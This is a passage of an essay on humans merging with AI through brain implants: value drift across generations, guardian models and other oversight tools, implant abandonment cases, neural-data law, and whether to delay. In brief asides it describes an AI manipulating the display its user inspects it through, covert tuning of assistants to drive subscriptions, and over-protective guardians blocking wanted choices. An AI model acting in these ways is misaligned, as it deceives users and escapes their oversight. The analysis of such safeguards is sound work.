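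Susan Schneider reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial You*. She thinks only a few centuries separate the invention of radio from the shift to AI, so we would be lucky to find a civilisation in between. She also suggests that some of these AI minds would keep traces of their makers' biology, because their makers may have modelled them on their own brains. They might still combine ideas the way language does, or recognise an object from any angle. Studying the brains of the species that made such a mind would help us understand it.

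These traces reveal much less about what a species valued than about how it thought. People still get goosebumps, inherited from furrier ancestors, but nobody could work out from goosebumps what people care about. A mind that could redesign itself might also remove the traces, or keep them only because they were useful.

### Three ways the values could go

Suppose that when merging begins, most people make sacrifices to look after their elderly parents. A thousand years later, their merged descendants might still do so for the same reasons. They might have some mixture of human and machine values. Or they might have kept only the values that helped them spread.

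A merged species is most likely to keep its original human values if people control which values pass to the next generation, can check them against a reliable record, and can stop anyone from passing on different ones. Machines can help, since software copies much more exactly than parents teach. But exact copying would also preserve people's mistakes. If Europeans had merged with machines in 1700 and copied their values exactly, their descendants might still approve of slavery.

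A blend is more likely if the machines have preferences of their own, both sides learn from each other at a similar rate, and neither can overrule the other. If only the people were learning, they would eventually adopt the machines' values, as with the woman and her exocortex. The machines would most likely have got their preferences from the companies that trained them, so a blend of human and machine values might really be a blend of most people's values with those of a few companies.

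Selection will tend to decide if the combinations of people and AI vary, pass on their differences and compete without anyone being able to limit the competition. Say that one family in a hundred has an assistant that nudges them to spend less on grandparents and more on children. They raise three children per couple while everyone else raises two, and the children keep the assistant. Their share of the population then grows like this:

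| Generations | Share with the new assistant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 18 | 94% |

At thirty years a generation, they become the majority after about 360 years, which leaves plenty of time for people to notice and object. If companies copied themselves once a year with the same advantage, it would take only 12 years.

Selection needn't remove everything people care about. It helped to produce human kindness, and grandparents who mind the children may give more help than they need. But usefulness would not protect the care of grandparents who are too ill to help anyone. And if waiting for people was a large enough disadvantage, AI with no human part might outcompete the merged species.

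### Who decides what gets copied

If astronomers detected a million-year-old machine civilisation and learned that its makers had merged with their AI instead of being displaced by it, they still couldn't conclude that the makers' values had survived. A single company might have supplied all the AI and, for centuries, kept whichever versions made people renew their subscriptions. The makers' descendants would then value whatever had kept people subscribing.

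AI that replaced an extinct species might still do what its makers would have wanted, much as the woman's silicon successor went on visiting her father. Merging does give the makers an advantage, because they are still there as the machine part develops and can object to what it is becoming, but their objections help little if nobody has to listen.

The red and green bacteria are a better guide here than the mitochondria. Both sets of wells began with the same mixture of two strains, and whether they ended up yellow depended on how the researchers chose which wells to copy. In a merged species, parents, a government or a company might make the equivalent choice. Rainey worries that states or religious groups would use the devices children inherit to further their own interests. Humans would then direct the species, but most of its people would have no say in what their children came to value.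 If nobody made the choice, people who disliked the result would have no one to persuade to change it.

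## Ways to keep the human part in charge

A species might take centuries to change its values, but the woman with thirty aids needs safeguards that work within her lifetime. Researchers have proposed ways to keep her machines acting on her values and help her catch their mistakes, but have tested few of these methods on people. She also needs to be able to stop using the machines, because a company has less reason to listen to a customer who can't leave.

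### Keeping the machine tied to her values

Clients can't check the work of doctors, lawyers and trustees, so the law makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to give AI models that interpret brain signals similar duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, because a person using a brain-computer interface can't see how the software has read her signals, and it may act within milliseconds, before she could object.

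One proposal is to add a second AI, a guardian model, to check each action the first AI proposes and block any that breaks a written set of rules. Experts such as doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. Suppose a paralysed man has a robotic arm, and his brain shows early signs of reaching before he is aware of wanting to. A system built only for speed might move the arm at once. The guardian would let the arm become more responsive but keep it still until he consciously decided to reach.

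This is a design on paper, and its success would depend on how often the guardian missed bad decisions and how often it blocked good ones. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 decisions the woman's assistant makes each day go against her wishes. A guardian that caught 95 per cent of them would let through only one a day. But if it also blocked 1 per cent of the 1,980 good decisions, it would stop about 20 things she wanted, roughly as many as the bad ones it caught. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that a guardian might be overprotective, for example by refusing to let a user share her brain data after she had weighed the risks and decided to do so. They suggest that it should warn her or ask questions, and then do as she says.

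The 95 per cent figure is also optimistic if both models miss the same problems. A guardian that received only the speech decoder's output would not detect anything disloyal in the word "better", even if the man had meant "bitter". And a fiduciary serves a client's best interests, which may differ from her values. If the woman wanted to give half her savings to famine relief, a guardian designed to protect her welfare might stop her. Like the child with the excellent trustee, she would be well served but not in charge, so she needs the power to overrule the guardian.

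Another proposal is to use brain data to teach AI what people value. Someone who types answers for half an hour produces about 18,000 bits, at 10 bits a second. A brain recording would contain far more, although much of it would be noise. A person judging a plan could supply separate signals of approval, disgust and amusement without having to describe them, instead of just approving or rejecting it. Brain data might also help an AI learn the concepts people think with, rather than other concepts that happen to predict their words. This would only require a device that reads brain signals. Thorsten Zander, who works on "passive" BCIs, which infer a user's mental state without a deliberate command, discusses the idea on the podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*.

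Researchers would first have to work out what the signals mean by matching them to what people say they feel. Some of the relevant brain regions are deep and hard to record from outside the skull. There is little evidence so far that the extra data would help. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, a summary from a working group at a 2023 workshop, lists limited access to human data and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems. And the woman might feel relieved at the thought of moving her father into a care home but still believe it would be wrong.

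One contributor to the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* objects that the hard part is getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim at all, rather than telling it what people value. This seems right about AI in general, because an AI could understand people's values without serving them, as a con man does with his victim's. But better data could still help an assistant that is already trying to serve its user and sometimes misreads her.

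### Keeping her able to notice mistakes

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should treat AI as part of their own thinking. They want engineers to make AI safe by designing the person and the AI as one system, an approach they call co-regulation, instead of constraining the AI from outside. The AI would show where its claims came from and how uncertain they were, let users compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes were high. People would still set goals and make moral judgments.

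They also draw on a distinction between relying on an AI too often and relying on it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. This distinction could help researchers test such features. Shaw and Nave's participants had trouble choosing the occasions, since they followed the chatbot's wrong answers nearly as often as its right ones. A good interface would widen the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. A general warning to be careful might only make people reject good and bad advice equally.

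Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework. They also aim for less than keeping the person in charge, because they define co-regulation as mutual shaping in which neither side fully controls what the person ends up believing. They doubt that ordinary supervision can work, because AI changes the habits of thought people use to supervise it. If they are right, the woman can't rely on prompts from the same AI, so she needs outside checks even more.

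Regular work without the machine would give her one. The colonoscopy study suggests, though not conclusively, that even experts can get worse at working alone within months. Aviation has a similar problem, and in 2013 the US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often to keep up their skills. The woman could make 20 decisions herself each evening before looking at her assistant's choices, which would influence hers. At three minutes each, that would take an hour. A man who can speak only through an implant can't reasonably go without it for a day, but he could turn off its language model for a few minutes and see how his words changed.

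If she found no mistakes, she still would not know whether there were none or she had missed them. Airports have the same difficulty with staff who watch X-ray screens and almost never see a weapon, so their software sometimes adds a fake one to the image of a bag. An independent tester could similarly plant mistakes among the decisions she reads. Suppose the tester plants 20 among the 600 decisions she reads in a month, and she finds eight. That suggests she recognises about 40 per cent of mistakes. If she also finds two real ones, there were probably about five among those 600, and so about 500 among the month's 60,000 decisions. This is a rough estimate from very few cases, and it would be badly wrong if the real mistakes were harder to recognise than the planted ones.

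Interfaces could also show what the machine has added. A speech implant could underline each word where the language model overrode the brain signal, and offer the rejected word beside it. A cursor could change colour as the copilot's share of control rose. These cues would be useful because people's feeling of agency is a poor guide to how much a machine has helped. They would matter a great deal as an implant's sensors degrade. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that the software is then likely to fill in the missing signals, and at some point it stops recovering the user's intentions and starts making them up.

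If the system underlined every other word, the user would soon ignore the lines. niplav also warns that a capable AI might learn how a person inspects it and arrange its own workings so that the display manipulates her. Today's speech decoders won't do that, but the risk is a reason to have someone other than the AI's maker build the display. An exocortex would be harder still, because its preference and the brain's would blend before the woman was aware of either. Engineers would have to record what the exocortex favoured before it and the brain settled on an answer.

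### Keeping a way out

More than 350 blind people received a retinal implant called the Argus II, whose maker, Second Sight, later became unable to support it. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small computer, which reduced it to 60 points of light and dark for the implant in the eye. This was enough to make out the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing. According to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), Second Sight wrote to users in July 2019 that it would stop making the device but that its support would not change. In March 2020 the company ran out of money and laid off most of its staff, without telling the users.

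One user, Ross Doerr, had just learned that he could get better software. When he phoned his therapist at the company, she told him that she had lost her job and he would not get the upgrade. Later his doctor wanted an MRI scan to look for a possible brain tumour, and Doerr couldn't find out whether the scan was safe with his implant. The company still had some spare glasses and processors, but it wrote to users about them only after reporters started investigating. Nobody could repair the implants themselves. Terry Byland, who has one in each eye, told Science Friday that the staff had worked hard and that everything went wrong when the funding ran out.

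Rita Leggett had the opposite problem, because surgeons removed a working implant that she wanted to keep. Its maker, NeuroVista, had spent $70 million on the device and its trial, and could not find enough new investors. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that the people running the trial let her keep it as long as they could. But the company would no longer have been there to help if the battery had run out or the site had become infected. She had no counselling afterwards, and six years later she wept when a journalist asked about it. The review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes trial participants who were willing to take out second mortgages to keep their devices.

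Developers disagree about whether companies wrong people in this way. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer calls it a grey area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit, and participants still consent. Zhao and Lin reply that competent patients can normally override their own earlier instructions about treatment. That is persuasive about what Leggett was entitled to want, but a new battery would still have required money, which someone has to set aside before the operation.

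If support cost $5,000 a year for each user, supporting 350 people for 20 years would cost $35 million before interest, half of what NeuroVista spent in total. A law requiring companies to deposit that much would protect users, but it would stop some start-ups from making devices. Insurance may not cover this cost. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* points out that insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining a device that is still experimental. Public funds could cover part of the cost, and a company could leave its software and designs with a third party, which would release them if the company closed.

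Doctors have at least begun to define what counts as abandoning a patient who has an implant. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that Michael Okun's group found only seven relevant articles among 734, then agreed on a definition with patients, companies and others. The definition includes failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) recommends a named contact for anyone whose implant stays in after a trial. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* reports that one Dutch ethics committee went further and asked that participants in a BCI trial be able to keep access at no cost if they wished.

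Besides support for keeping a device, a user needs to be able to give it up. She could add one aid at a time, try it for a month, and stay able to do the job the old way. This would be easy with a calendar and much harder with an exocortex. Planned breaks would have to start before her brain had learned which options the exocortex tends to select. If surgeons had replaced brain tissue, she might have no old way to return to.

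Control over updates also matters, because an update can change an implant in ways its user never agreed to. She could have the right to refuse an update and to return to an earlier version. But refusing every update might leave her implant open to hackers, so companies would need to send security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. If the AI runs on the company's servers, the old version lasts only as long as the company is willing to run it.

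### The company as a third party

The woman usually shares control of her machines with a company, which trains them and can change them or shut them down. The company's investors expect a return. Often this does her no harm, since a company that serves its customers badly will lose them. But switching is harder with a brain implant than with a phone, because replacing an implant takes surgery. The company may also earn more if she uses the product more than is good for her.

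Some company control over the assistant is reasonable. If a user asked her assistant to help her defraud her father, most people would want it to refuse. The refusal limits what she can do, but she can see it and object. If the company secretly made her more eager to renew her subscription, she couldn't object because she wouldn't know it had happened.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an independent trust could hold users' brain data and let the company use it only in ways that served users. That would limit what the company knew about them but not what the implant did. They also suggest that companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh other interests against profit. In Delaware, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so users would have to rely on the directors' good will. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia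 partnerships* reports that participants expected companies, academics and doctors to coordinate their long-term care, and warns that sharing responsibility can leave nobody responsible.

### The law at the end of 2026

Most laws about brain data protect privacy. A company could obey these laws and never show a person's brain recordings to anyone, but still use the recordings to influence that person.

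| Measure | Does it protect privacy? | Does it protect control? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Possibly, but the leading case concerned data |
| Neural data laws in US states | Yes | Very little |
| EU AI Act | Not its main purpose | Partly, by banning some manipulation |
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes | Yes, but it isn't binding |
| China's research guidelines | Yes | Partly, through consent and the right to leave a study |

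In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect physical and mental integrity as technology develops, with special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment and had used one of the company's headsets. The headset only read signals, so the court did not have to decide how the constitution applies to devices that change a user's mind.

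California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and a similar change in Connecticut took effect in July 2026. These laws give people some say over what companies do with their data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have drafted an amendment to California's law that would also start to protect human control, by forbidding companies to use neural data against a consumer's best interests and requiring them to monitor any AI agent that interprets it.

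The EU's AI Act comes closest among the binding laws. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulation or through techniques they can't consciously perceive, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible way of doing this. But a device that shifted the woman's priorities by two points a year might never do enough harm at any one time for the ban to apply.

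UNESCO adopted its recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Zhao and Lin, it aims to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, the freedom to make one's own decisions about one's brain activity. It is not legally binding. Scholars disagree about whether people need new "neurorights". Bublitz argues that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. For someone in Leggett's position, what the rights are called matters less than whether a court would require anyone to maintain her device, and none of these measures clearly guarantees that.

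The question is becoming urgent in China, which in March 2026 became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for ordinary clinical use. China's guidelines let participants leave a study at any time, but Zhao and Lin found nothing in them about what should then happen to the implant. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing one. Zhao and Lin worry that, without a similar arrangement for keeping implants, hospitals will treat removal as the default.

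### Whether to wait

Many of these safeguards would fail against a capable machine part that worked against its user. One response is to avoid deep merging, such as implants that write to healthy brains or take over part of their thinking, until engineers can reliably give AI the aims they intend.

The argument for waiting is that connecting too early could do more harm than connecting too late. If people connect themselves to an AI with different aims from theirs, it could change the people who are supposed to correct it, perhaps permanently. If they wait and the AI proves trustworthy, they can still connect later, and as Shulman pointed out, it could help build the interface. niplav adds that brain interfaces would also help the people who are making AI more powerful, so the interfaces wouldn't necessarily give safety research a lead.

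The usual objection to waiting is that by the time anyone could trust the machines, people who had waited might be too slow and too poor to influence them.

Let p be the chance that the AI is untrustworthy, L the loss from merging with it if it is, and C the cost of having waited if it isn't. Waiting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If a bad merger would do ten times as much harm as waiting unnecessarily, waiting is better whenever the chance of a bad merger is above about 9 per cent. But if people who fell behind could never catch up, waiting unnecessarily might do as much harm as a bad merger, and the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people who fell behind could catch up.

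The reply also depends on deep merging letting people keep up, which is doubtful if brains remain slow while AI keeps improving. No one can buy an exocortex yet, and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* warned that the hardware might arrive after human-level AI, in which case people would lose very little by declining to merge now. The reply is stronger for a single worker whose colleagues have all merged. If she waited, she alone would be at a disadvantage, while a rule that applied to everyone would spare her that choice. A limit on AI's capabilities would also reduce what people lose by waiting.

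People could delay the riskiest devices without delaying all of them. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns is exploring whether BCIs could, within about five years, help people oversee advanced AI in real time and step in faster. Devices that only read brain signals might be enough for some of this. Many people with ALS die within five years of their first symptoms, so if medical implants were delayed, a man with the disease could lose his only chance to speak to his family again. A speech decoder has no goals of its own, and the chance that it will act against him is tiny.

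Someone would also have to decide when a general delay should end. The AI companies know the most about whether their models can be trusted, but they would profit from saying the models are trustworthy.
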